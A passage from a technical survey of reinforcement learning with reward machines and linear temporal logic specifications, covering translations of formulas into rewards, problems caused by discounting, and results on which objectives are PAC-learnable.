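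CRM and HRM need fewer interactions with the environment than the baseline but more computation. A single office task took 2.5 seconds with the baseline, 11.9 with CRM and 16.1 with HRM. Learning ten water-world tasks together took 3.1, 23.4 and 37.1 hours respectively. The extra time is worthwhile if each interaction uses a physical robot, but not if the simulator is fast and the baseline can already solve the task.

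In 2026, Krug and Neider compared existing reward-machine methods with a variant whose edges test the environment's state directly instead of using a labelling function. The variant matched those methods and outperformed the ordinary reinforcement-learning baselines.

### A common target for other languages

Drawing a reward machine by hand is awkward for some tasks, and no single language suits all of them. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed translating every language into reward machines and developing learning algorithms only for those, which avoids the work of writing a separate algorithm for each language. The source languages it lists include LTLf, LDLf, past-time LTL, regular expressions, the safety and guarantee parts of LTL, and subsets of the agent-programming language Golog and of TLA+, a language for designing concurrent systems.

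As in the method of Bacchus and colleagues, the engineer lists formulas with a reward for each, (r₁ : φ₁), …, (rₙ : φₙ). The translation has two steps:

1. Turn each formula φₖ into a deterministic finite automaton with mₖ states.
2. Run all the automata side by side as one machine. At each step, its reward is the sum of the rₖ for which automaton k has just moved into an accepting state or stayed in one.

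Camacho and colleagues prove that the machine gives exactly the rewards that the list specifies, and that it has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states. For example, three formulas, each with a four-state automaton, need at most 64 states. As before, turning a formula into an automaton is the step that takes the most computation.

The engineer still has to write a formula that is true only when the reward is due. The formula F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration stays true after delivery, so Camacho and colleagues add a clause requiring that, once the robot has coffee, *office* is true at the last step of the history and no earlier.

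### Stacks, counters and endless tasks

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen et al., 2025) adds a stack to reward machines. A stack is a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the most recent item. It lets the machine handle nested structure, such as matching brackets or procedures that call themselves. In the paper's main example, a robot searches a maze for treasure and has to return by exactly the same route. The machine puts each outward move on the stack, then removes the most recent one each time the robot reverses it on the way back. A finite reward machine would need a different state for every possible outward route.

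A policy that depends on the whole stack has the same difficulty, since four directions and up to ten moves give 1,398,101 possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that depend on only the top k symbols of the stack. With k = 1 there are five possibilities, an empty stack or one of the four directions. This is enough in the maze because the top symbol determines the next move back, but in other tasks the restriction can exclude the optimal policy. To check for this, they solve the task with the full stack, up to a maximum size, and test whether all situations with the same top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions.

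In the experiments, the agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack learned to solve mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 squares. The agent that saw the full stack learned to solve only the smallest, as did a Q-learning agent based on *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), which adds counters to reward machines instead of a stack. These automata can express more than pushdown machines, because two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, but encoding a route as a number makes the counters very large. On a counting task, in which the agent had to observe one event as often as it had observed another, a counter agent with relabelled experiences did about as well as the top-symbol agent.

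Varricchione and colleagues also compared a pushdown reward machine with a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember. In the larger of two water worlds, only the agent with the machine learned the task. The machine gave the agent a description of the task as well as a memory, so the result does not show that a stack is a better memory than a recurrent network.

Omega-regular reward machines extend the approach to requirements on infinite runs. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) combines the numerical rewards of a reward machine with a yes-or-no condition on the whole run. For example, the condition could require the robot to visit two offices infinitely often, while the rewards score its deliveries. The paper's algorithm needs no model of the environment and finds policies within any chosen distance of the optimum. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL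 and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) instead translates such conditions into machines whose rewards are averaged over the infinite run.

### Hand-written numbers on hand-drawn edges

The main objection to reward machines is that someone still has to define the transitions and choose the rewards. A machine with one state can express any Markov reward, so an engineer could write one that gives 1 each time the robot reaches the coffee machine and 5 for reaching the office, and the robot would loop just as it did under the original reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that reward machines do not in general stop an agent from finding unintended ways to maximise reward, though they may make tasks that unfold over time easier to specify.

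One response is to have a program translate formulas into the reward machine's transitions. With a single formula, the engineer chooses only one positive reward, and its size doesn't affect which policy is optimal. With several formulas, the engineer again has to weigh rewards against each other, for example by deciding how many deliveries would offset one broken decoration.

A reward machine also makes some faults easier to see. A reward on an edge that leads back to the same state is clearly visible in a diagram, while in ordinary code the loop may arise only from the interaction of several terms. But the patrol machine correctly rewards a loop too, so a reader can't tell whether a loop is a fault without knowing what the engineer intended.

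Even a correct reward machine with a single reward of 1 can produce a different optimal policy from the formula it encodes, because the agent maximises discounted return. Suppose the robot already has its coffee and can take either a five-step corridor, with a 2% chance of breaking a decoration, or a safe fifty-step detour. The detour is more likely to satisfy the formula. With γ = 0.99, however, the expected discounted return is 0.98 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.94, for the corridor and 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61, for the detour, so the robot takes the corridor.

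## Turning a temporal formula into a reward

The office robot took the risky corridor even though its reward machine encoded the right formula, because discounting made a quick delivery worth more than a certain one. Whether a designer can avoid this depends on how the formula becomes a reward. Alur and colleagues describe the usual procedure in four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it.
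2. Combine the automaton with the environment into a product MDP.
3. Attach rewards to the product's transitions, so that a high total or average reward roughly corresponds to acceptance.
4. Run a standard algorithm such as Q-learning on the product.

The automaton and the product can represent the formula exactly. Most of the errors come in with the rewards.

### Choosing an automaton

LTLf is interpreted over finite traces, so a deterministic finite automaton is enough to represent a formula. Adalat and Belardinelli, like Camacho and colleagues, turn this automaton into a reward machine by attaching rewards to its accepting states.

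LTL formulas about infinite traces need other acceptance rules. A Büchi automaton, like the one for patrolling two offices, accepts a trace if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. A deterministic Büchi automaton can express G F office but not F G office. To accept a robot that settles in the office for good, it would have to reach an accepting state after some finite stay there. It would then also accept a robot that keeps leaving the office but each time returns and stays long enough to reach an accepting state, which violates F G office.

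Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton. The automaton has a list of pairs of state sets (Gᵢ, Bᵢ), and it accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, it visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often. For F G office, two states are enough, "inside" and "outside", with a single pair, G₁ = {inside} and B₁ = {outside}.

The other common choice is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which keeps the simpler acceptance rule but is nondeterministic at first, so several moves may be possible on the same input. For F G office, the automaton stays in its starting state until it takes a move that represents a guess that the robot will never leave the office again. After that move, every step inside the office is accepting, and a single step outside means that run can no longer be accepted. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one sequence of moves leads to acceptance.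 In a product MDP, the moves have to be chosen during the run, and Alur and colleagues describe how this choice becomes an extra action for the agent.

Guessing can go wrong because the agent can't see the future. Suppose that a lift takes the robot up or down with equal probability, and that the specification allows either. A badly designed automaton might require a guess at the direction before the lift moves, and accept only if the guess is right. Every run satisfies the specification, but the best policy in the product succeeds only half the time. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "good for MDPs" for automata that never cause such a loss, whatever the environment. The automaton for F G office is good for MDPs because the agent can put off its guess until it has settled in the office.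 Such an automaton exists for every omega-regular objective (any set of infinite traces that a finite automaton can recognise), and therefore for every LTL formula.

### A petrol station, exactly once

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses the example of an autonomous car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. In LTL, this is ¬petrol U (petrol ∧ X G ¬petrol). The environment has two states, the road and the station. On the road, the car can drive on or turn into the station, and from the station it returns to the road. The proposition *petrol* is true on the transition into the station.

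The Rabin automaton counts visits, with q₀ for none, q₁ for one and q₂ for more than one. Its single pair requires q₁ infinitely often and forbids nothing. Since the count never goes down, this means that the automaton must reach q₁ and stay there. The product has five reachable states:

| Product state | Drive on | Turn in, or return to the road |
|---|---|---|
| (road, q₀) | (road, q₀) | (station, q₁) |
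| (station, q₁) | – | (road, q₁) |
| (road, q₁) | (road, q₁) | (station, q₂) |
| (station, q₂) | – | (road, q₂) |
| (road, q₂) | (road, q₂) | (station, q₂) |

Without the automaton's state, no reward function can capture this task through its limit-average reward, the undiscounted long-run average reward per step. A car that refuels once and a car that never refuels both end up driving along the road forever, so they have the same average. Even a designer who knows every transition probability can't avoid this. In the product, a reward of 1 for each step in q₁ and 0 for every other step works, because the average is 1 if the car visits the station exactly once and 0 otherwise.

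In environments with chance, the important structures in the product are its end components. An end component is a set of states, with some permitted actions in each, where those actions can take the agent from any state in the set to any other but never out of the set. It is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains a state in Gᵢ and none in Bᵢ. The car's product has one accepting end component, the state (road, q₁) with the action "drive on".

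A run that satisfies the formula will, with probability 1, eventually enter an accepting end component and stay in it. Maximising the probability of satisfaction therefore means maximising the probability of reaching such a component. If the transition probabilities are known, a program can find the accepting end components by graph search and compute the best policy by linear programming. A reinforcement-learning agent starts without knowing these probabilities, so the reward has to guide it to an accepting component.

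### Why discounting misleads

Consider the formula F goal and two policies. Policy A reaches the goal on its first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it. Policy B has a 1% chance of reaching the goal on each step until it succeeds, so it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. Policy B is therefore better for this formula.

Suppose that the agent gets a single reward of 1 for being at the goal, so that arriving on step k is worth γᵏ. If B succeeds with probability p on each step, the values are

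V(A) = 0.9γ and V(B) = pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, A is worth about 0.89 and B about 0.50, so the agent learns the wrong policy. Raising γ to 0.9999 fixes this case by making B worth 0.99 and A 0.90. But if B succeeds with probability 0.0001 per step, its value falls back to 0.50. In general, B is worth more than A only if 1 − γ is less than p / (9(1 − p)). The designer can always choose a high enough γ for a given p, but p is one of the transition probabilities that the agent is supposed to learn.

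### Which translations exist

Alur and colleagues formalized this observation as a theorem. They define an optimality-preserving translation as a procedure that takes the formula and the environment's states, actions and labels, but not its transition probabilities, and produces a reward. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy optimal for the resulting reward must also be optimal for the formula.

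They prove that no such translation to discounted reward machines exists for reachability formulas such as F goal. Their proof uses an environment in which the agent can go straight for the goal or enter a waiting state. If going straight never fails and waiting never ends, only going straight satisfies the formula, so a correct reward must give it a higher return by some margin. Suppose the probabilities change slightly, so that going straight occasionally fails and the waiting state always leads to the goal, but only after a very long time. Waiting is now optimal. However, almost all of a discounted return comes from the early steps, which are nearly unchanged, so going straight still has the higher return. A larger reward machine doesn't help, because the proof covers any reward that depends on the history so far. The proof also extends to safety formulas such as G ¬decoration.

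Limit-average rewards do better. For the formula F goal, a two-state machine gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 on every step afterwards. A run's average is then 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected average equals its satisfaction probability. In the earlier example, A gets 0.9 and B gets 1, however slow B is. For a safety formula, the machine gives 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards.

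But Alur and colleagues also prove that no machine of this kind works for G F office if it reads only labels. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for each step in the office, a robot that returns there every thousand steps satisfies the formula with certainty but averages 0.001. A robot that has a 90% chance of settling in the office, and otherwise falls into a stairwell, is less likely to satisfy the formula but averages 0.9.

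The designer could add memory so that the machine gives a reward of 1 on every step if the last visit was less than 2,000 steps ago. This fails in a building where a round takes a million steps. Any finite machine has some such limit. A trace in which *office* is true rarely enough, but still infinitely often, earns almost the same average reward as a trace in which it is never true again.

### Rewards that need the right parameter

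Researchers were using rewards for LTL formulas several years before these theorems. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) bases its reward directly on the Rabin condition. For a pair (Gᵢ, Bᵢ), the agent gets a positive reward in Gᵢ, a negative one in Bᵢ and 0 elsewhere. The learner runs once for each pair, and a graph search then checks which of the learned policies satisfies the formula. Sadigh and colleagues state that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the method will find one for at least one pair, given a discount factor close enough to 1 and a large enough penalty. For formulas that no policy satisfies with probability 1, their only evidence is two case studies, a grid world and a traffic network, in which the learned policies were reasonable.

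The guarantee fails if different random outcomes require different pairs. Suppose a lift takes the robot at random to one of two floors, where it must then stay. Each floor has one office, and the formula is F G office1 ∨ F G office2. The robot can satisfy it with probability 1 by settling in whichever office it can reach. The natural Rabin automaton has one pair for each office. The rewards for office 1 give every state on the other floor the same penalty, so an optimal policy may do anything there, including wandering the corridor forever. The rewards for office 2 cause the same problem on office 1's floor. Each run of the learner therefore guarantees a satisfaction probability of only one half.

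*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) combines the pairs in one learning problem by adding a pair's index to the state, which increases the number of states only linearly. It also covers environments with an opponent. Its convergence guarantee holds for discount factors above some threshold.

Using a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids the pairs, but a fixed reward for each visit to an accepting state doesn't always preserve optimality under discounting. Alur and colleagues recount that later methods therefore changed what the agent maximises. In a 2019 scheme by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, each visit to an accepting state moves the run to an extra "sink" state with a small probability, 1 − λ, and the agent maximises the probability of reaching the sink. A run with infinitely many accepting visits reaches it with probability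 1, however long the time between visits, so the scheme ranks policies A and B correctly.

The sink scheme is sensitive to the number of visits to accepting states instead of the number of steps, so it can overrate runs that make many such visits and then stop. In the G F office task, for example, one route might pass the office on every lap but carry a 1% chance per lap of trapping the robot forever. This route satisfies the formula with probability 0, but with λ = 0.99 it reaches the sink with probability (1 − λ)/(1 − 0.99λ), or about 0.50. The robot would therefore prefer it to a route with a 40% chance of leading to a safe patrol. Raising λ to 0.9999 lowers the first route's probability of reaching the sink to 0.01 and corrects the ranking, but if the risk per lap were one in a million, that probability would be 0.99 even with the higher λ.

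Eventual discounting, a method by Voloshin and colleagues, has the same strength and weakness. It discounts only on steps with a positive reward, so waiting does not reduce the return. With γ = 0.99 and returns scaled so that endless visits are worth 1, the two routes again have values of 0.50 and 0.40.

A 2020 method by Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues uses two discount factors, γ₁ in accepting states and a larger γ₂ in all others. The agent gets a reward of 1 − γ₁ in accepting states and 0 elsewhere. If both factors are below 1, this is an ordinary discounted problem. Alur and colleagues show that an algorithm with a single discount factor can solve it too, because discounting more heavily in some states is equivalent to adding a chance that the run ends there. But waiting once again slightly reduces the agent's return, so γ₂ has to be high enough for the speed of the environment, and γ₁ for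 the number of visits to accepting states before a possible failure.

For any given environment, sufficiently high values make the sink scheme and the two-discount scheme correct. The thresholds depend on the transition probabilities, so designers pick a large default and hope it is large enough. But Kazemi and colleagues point out that algorithms for discounted returns converge more slowly and can become unstable as the discount factor approaches 1.

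### A reward machine that reads transitions

Alur and colleagues left open whether limit-average reward machines built for a particular set of states and actions could capture every LTL formula. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that they can, and that they can also capture every omega-regular objective. These machines read transitions, (s, a, s′), instead of only their labels.

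The construction is simpler if the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Even then, giving a reward of 1 for every step in an accepting end component can reward doing nothing. Suppose a robot in the corridor can either stay there or step into the office, from which it returns to the corridor, and the formula is G F office. The corridor and office together form an accepting end component, so a robot that stays in the corridor forever would get the full reward while violating the formula.

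The paper's machine therefore uses smaller accepting end components in which each state has only one permitted action. Here, the robot must step into the office and then step back. It gets a reward of 1 for each step as long as it keeps to these actions, and 0 forever once it deviates. If it never deviates, it visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1, so it satisfies the formula. The machine needs only one more state than the Rabin automaton.

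If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also records every transition that has occurred and computes the components from that record. It may reward the agent for staying in what looks like an accepting component but isn't. If so, the missing transition will eventually occur with probability 1, and the machine will then correct its rewards. A new transition also gives an agent that had lost its reward another chance to earn it.

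The drawback is the machine's size, because it has a separate state for each possible record. The car example has two locations, three automaton states, two actions and two possible next locations, which makes 24 conceivable transitions and 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, possible records.

This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem for G F office. That theorem concerns a single machine that reads only labels and must work in every environment, and some environments have rounds too long for its memory. Here, the designer builds a new machine for each set of states and actions, so a larger building gets a larger machine. Each machine also rewards every step of a suitable route, however rarely the route passes the office.

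The translation tolerates small errors, because a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. To find such policies, the paper's algorithm runs a discounted learner repeatedly, using γ = 1 − 1/k in round k and increasing the accuracy each round. With probability 1, every policy from some round onwards is optimal, but no one can compute that round in advance.

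### Average rewards without resets

Kazemi and colleagues avoid the exponential machine by restricting both the formulas and the environments. Their method is for agents that learn over one unbroken run, such as a controller in a factory that nobody can restart after each attempt. The environment must be communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The formula must be an absolute liveness property, meaning that adding any finite beginning to a satisfying trace gives another satisfying trace. F office, G F office and F G office all qualify, but G ¬decoration doesn't, because one broken decoration at the start would violate it.

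Under these two conditions, the best satisfaction probability is always 0 or 1. The agent therefore never has to choose between likely and certain success, and the stairwell problem that made the simple reward fail for G F office can't occur. A reward of 1 for each accepting transition is then nearly enough.

The product may still have dead ends even if the environment has none. For (F G a) ∨ (F G ¬a), the automaton can commit to one half of the formula and be unable to switch to the other. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that incurs a penalty and returns the automaton, but not the environment, to its starting state. The reset is harmless because the formula doesn't depend on how the trace began. Their proof requires a penalty large enough to make endless resetting not worthwhile, and the threshold again depends on the unknown environment. A penalty of 1 was enough in eight of their ten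 test problems, and the other two needed 2 and 150.

The new method was compared with the sink scheme and the two-discount scheme, both using Q-learning. In the first test, all three learned from a single run of 10 million steps, with 200 random combinations of settings for each method on each problem. On many problems, neither older scheme found a satisfying policy with any combination, while the new method found one on every problem with at least some combinations. This test favours the new method, since the older schemes were designed for learning with restarts.

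When Kazemi and colleagues let the older schemes restart and tuned all the settings by hand, the new method, still without restarts, was the fastest on three problems and the slowest on three. On a small frozen-lake grid it took 1 second, against 20 for the sink scheme and 10 for the two-discount scheme, but on a double grid it took 16 seconds and the others took about 3. The largest product had 15,426 states, so the results show little about problems that need neural networks.

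Kazemi and colleagues also let the designer add an ordinary reward, which the agent maximises among the policies that satisfy the formula. Suppose the robot must visit the office infinitely often but earns 1 for every step it spends elsewhere. It can satisfy the formula and still average 1 by making its visits ever rarer, which requires unlimited memory. With finite memory, it can get as close to 1 as the designer likes. In seven tests of this kind, the learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1 and earned close to the highest possible average reward.

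## What can be learned from finite experience

The limit-average algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* converges to optimal policies, but with no bound on how much experience it needs. For most LTL formulas, no algorithm can have such a bound without some knowledge of the environment's transition probabilities.

### A guarantee with a deadline

The usual standard for a learning guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The engineer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After N steps of experience, the algorithm must produce a policy π whose satisfaction probability V(π) is within ε of the best possible value V*, with probability at least 1 − δ:

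Pr( V(π) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

For example, suppose the best policy delivers the coffee safely with probability 0.98. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least nine training runs in ten should give a policy that succeeds with probability 0.93 or more.

Yang and colleagues (2021) let N depend on the formula but require it to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. N cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. They call a formula PAC-learnable if one algorithm meets this standard for every environment and labelling function.

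### Two doors

Yang and colleagues use two tiny environments to show what goes wrong. In an office version of their example, the robot stands in a corridor with two doors, and the formula is F office. One door leads to the office and the other to a stairwell from which the robot can't return. The office is behind the left door in one environment and behind the right door in the other. Both doors stick, so each push opens a door with only a small probability p and otherwise changes nothing. The best policy keeps pushing the correct door and reaches the office with probability 1, however small p is.

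The two buildings look the same until a door opens. The probability that the robot sees a door open in N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. With N = 1,000, this bound is about 63% if p is 0.001, but about 0.1% if p is 0.000001.

If no door has opened, the robot has to guess, and hedging doesn't help. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1, so with ε below one half, no policy is within ε of the best in both. In at least one building, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

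N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

No single N is enough for every p. For δ = 0.1, the robot needs at least 1,609 steps if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is 0.000001.

The argument holds even if the learner can put the robot in any state and try any action there, as in a simulator, so it doesn't depend on poor exploration. It does depend on the formula having no deadline. Without one, choosing the wrong door lowers the probability of success from 1 to 0. If the robot had only 100 steps to reach the office and p were 0.000001, even the best policy would succeed about 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong door would make little difference to the probability of success.

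### Which formulas are learnable

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a trace satisfies it. To extend the two-door argument beyond F office, they look for a trace that satisfies the formula by repeating some pattern forever, but that could turn into a violation after any number of repetitions. For G ¬decoration, the pattern is an empty corridor and the violation is a broken decoration. They label the two-door environment so that the robot produces the pattern while it waits. One door continues the pattern forever and the other leads to the violation, so the robot must again find the right door to satisfy the formula.

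Every formula outside the guarantee class has a satisfying trace with a repeating pattern that could still turn into a violation after any number of repetitions, and every formula outside the safety class has a violating trace that could still turn into a success in the same way. Since the finitary formulas are those in both classes, every other formula has at least one of these traces.

The coffee errand, F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration, is therefore not PAC-learnable. It becomes learnable if the robot has 200 steps to deliver the coffee and the ban on breaking decorations covers only those steps. For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues derive an explicit bound by turning the formula into an automaton, giving a reward of 1 for acceptance and applying an existing algorithm for tasks with a fixed length. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of steps is at most

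( |S| D |A| H³ / ε² + |S|² D² |A| H⁴ / ε ) × log(1/δ)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, D is the number of automaton states, and H is the number of steps needed to determine whether the formula is satisfied. The bound contains no transition probabilities, so it holds however stiff the doors are.

The PAC bound can also be too large to guarantee a practical training time. For the 200-step errand on a grid of 100 squares with four actions, the automaton needs about 400 states because it has to track both the step count and the coffee. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁰ steps, which would take a simulator running a million steps per second about ten million years. This is a worst-case upper bound, and an algorithm may learn the errand far sooner.

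Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for safety formulas and noted that the proof can be adapted to reachability. They define the guarantee slightly differently, as a bound on how many times the algorithm's current policy is worse than ε-optimal in an endless run. Their theorem is weaker because it shows only that at least one safety formula is unlearnable, whereas Yang and colleagues' result covers every non-finitary formula.

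Their environment for safety resembles a choice between two parking places. One is perfectly safe, and in the other the robot has a tiny chance of knocking over a decoration at each step. If that chance is one in a million, the robot will get through 1,000 steps in the risky place without an accident 99.9% of the time. But if it parks there forever, it will knock over a decoration with probability 1. A tiny error in an estimated transition probability can therefore change a policy's probability of satisfying the specification from 1 to 0, which can't happen with discounted rewards.

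Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms need more experience when p is smaller. They combined five ways of deriving rewards from LTL, including the sink and two-discount schemes, with three learning algorithms. One test used the two-door environment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and training runs of 10 to 100,000 steps. The other used a grid world with traps and squares that sometimes held the agent in place. They trained many times in each setting and counted how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best.

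In the two-door environment, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 with more experience, and smaller values of p required more experience. The other environment gave similar results for all 15 combinations. Yang and colleagues describe the required experience as growing exponentially. However, they reduced p by a constant factor each time, and growth proportional to 1/p, which the lower bound already requires, would look exponential on that scale. The experiments illustrate the theorem but add little evidence for it, because one environment came from the proof and the experiments could test only existing algorithms.

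### Knowing more about the environment

The simplest way to restore a guarantee is to assume a lower limit on every non-zero transition probability. If the engineer knows that each door opens at least once in 1,000 pushes on average, 1,609 pushes are enough for 90% confidence in the two-door building. Yang and colleagues report that an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) gives a PAC guarantee for LTL on this basis. But someone has to supply the limit, and setting it too high voids the guarantee, while setting it too low makes training longer than necessary. The limit can be hard to set for a physical robot, because the events that matter most may be so rare that nobody has seen one.

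One could also assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. This solves the two-door problem, because the engineer then knows which door leads to the office. But it does not help when either door can lead to either place, and one leads to the office nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. The possible transitions are then the same in both buildings, so the robot again has to wait for doors to open.

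Some limit on how slowly the environment behaves is still necessary. Alur and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu as an example of learning with known structure. Yang and colleagues add that the algorithm's guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state. That time is usually unknown too.

An algorithm can also work without such knowledge and report how good its policy is known to be. In 2019, Ashok and colleagues did this for guarantee formulas with an algorithm that runs for a set time and returns a policy along with a value of ε for that policy. In the two-door building, if no door has opened, the only justified value is 1, which gives no information about the policy.

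### Changing the objective

If nobody knows enough about the environment, the engineer can change the task instead. Adding a deadline makes any LTL formula finitary, and several specification languages have deadlines built in. The engineer then chooses the horizon H instead of estimating it from the environment. But the guarantee is only relative to the best policy under the deadline. If the doors open once in a million pushes and the deadline is 100 steps, a useless policy is very nearly optimal. The specification also doesn't restrict what the robot does after the deadline.

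Geometric LTL, which Littman, Topcu and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces the fixed deadline with a random one. Each "always", "eventually" or "until" operator expires with probability θ at every step. F_θ office means the robot reaches the office before the operator expires, and G_θ ¬decoration means it breaks no decoration before then. With θ = 0.01, an operator lasts 100 steps on average.

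A run that first reaches the office at step k satisfies F_θ office with probability (1 − θ)^k. This equals the discounted value of a single reward of 1 at step k with γ = 1 − θ, so geometric LTL shares discounting's fault of ranking a quick but uncertain success above a slow but certain one. Late violations also have little effect. With θ = 0.01, a run in which the robot first breaks a decoration at step 500 still satisfies G_θ ¬decoration with probability 0.993.

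In exchange, geometric LTL is PAC-learnable, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove. If all of a formula's operators expire at the same step, nothing later can affect whether the trace satisfies it. To estimate the satisfaction probability of any trace to within ε, it is therefore enough to read the first

H = log ε / log(1 − θ₁θ₂…θₙ)

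steps, where θ₁ to θₙ are the expiry probabilities. For one operator with θ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, H is about 300. For the coffee errand, which has three temporal operators, it is about 3 million. The second figure is very loose, because it waits for all three to expire together, while each lasts only 100 steps on average.

The same paper gives a general test for learnability. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. F office fails for any ε below 1. A run that never reaches the office scores 0, and a run that matches it for H steps and then reaches the office scores 1, so they differ by 1 however large H is. Discounted rewards pass because, if no reward is larger than 1 in size, everything after step H adds at most γ^H/(1 − γ), which is below 0.1 when γ = 0.99 and H = 688.

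Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable if only the amount of experience matters. If the computation must also finish, it is enough for the objective to be computable, meaning that a program can approximate a run's score to any chosen accuracy after reading finitely many steps. The same program can be used to compute H.

The proof cuts each run off at H steps and treats the whole history as the state. For the office grid with 100 squares, four actions and H = 688, the number of possible histories has about 1,800 digits. The 2023 definition therefore drops the requirement that N be polynomial, so "PAC-learnable" here means only that some finite bound exists. Discounted reward machines don't need such a large construction, because the product of the environment and the machine is an ordinary discounted problem, for which efficient PAC algorithms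 exist.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. Yang and colleagues describe an objective that gives 0 to the infinite trace *abaabaaab…*, in which each run of *a* is longer than the last, and 1 to every other trace. This objective is not continuous, but no finite environment produces that trace with positive probability, so every policy is optimal and no learning is needed.

The paper also shows that the two-discount scheme is PAC-learnable for any fixed pair of discount factors, and that similar proofs apply to the sink scheme and the rewards of Sadigh and colleagues. This doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, because although a learner can find a nearly optimal policy for the scheme's reward in bounded time, that policy is only sure to be good for the formula if the discount factors are high enough for the environment. The unknown is now how high to set the discount factors, rather than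 how long to train.

### Giving up the deadline

Another option is to keep the formula and make no assumptions about the probabilities, but give up any bound on N. Alur and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm could converge to the best satisfaction probability for every LTL formula. In 2024, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* showed that one can, using its limit-average construction. In the two-door building, such an algorithm eventually finds the right door, because one of the doors will open sooner or later.

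Convergence is less reassuring in the parking example. A robot that has settled in the risky place will eventually break a decoration and learn to move, but until then its experience looks just like that of a robot in the safe place. An engineer who stops training can't tell whether the last policy came before or after that breakage.

### Is the logic to blame?

Ordinary numerical rewards have the same problem as temporal logic if the agent maximises their long-run average. Alur and colleagues draw this conclusion from their proof. A limit-average reward can encode a safety formula exactly, so a PAC algorithm for all limit-average rewards would also be a PAC algorithm for safety formulas, and none can exist. Researchers had long known that average-reward learning needs extra assumptions about the environment.

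The objection is right about the cause. Finitary LTL is learnable and limit-average rewards are not, so learnability depends on whether events arbitrarily far in the future can still matter substantially, not on whether the engineer writes a formula or a reward. But the usual defaults differ. Most engineers who write rewards also discount them, which makes the objective learnable because rewards in the distant future then count for almost nothing. LTL has no discount, so an engineer who writes G ¬decoration has specified an unlearnable objective, perhaps unintentionally.

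Alur and colleagues prove that no reduction of safety formulas to discounted rewards can guarantee that every policy nearly optimal for the reward is also nearly optimal for the formula. This holds even if the reduction can modify the environment, as long as each step in the modified environment uses at most one step in the real one.

### Consequences for practice

The theorem concerns the worst environment consistent with what the learner knows. Most offices are easier than that, since their doors don't open only once in a million pushes. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. The theorem is therefore not a reason to expect a robot to fail at the coffee errand, or to prefer a hand-written reward.

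Neither a long training run nor a test of the finished policy can by itself certify that the policy satisfies a formula without a deadline. Suppose a robot has a one-in-100,000 chance of breaking a decoration at each step. It will get through a 10,000-step test without breaking one about 90% of the time, yet it satisfies G ¬decoration with probability 0. If the specification covers only one eight-hour shift of 28,800 steps, the same robot satisfies it about 75% of the time, and an engineer can estimate that figure by running enough shifts.

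## What each language can and cannot express

Researchers often recommend a specification language for its expressive power. For example, Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls LTL highly expressive. But "express" has two meanings in this literature. It can refer to the sets of traces that a language can mark as successes, or to the rankings of policies that an objective in the language can produce. An LTL formula separates good traces from bad ones exactly but treats all traces within each group alike, whereas a Markov reward can rank many policies without classifying traces as good or bad.

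### Sets of traces

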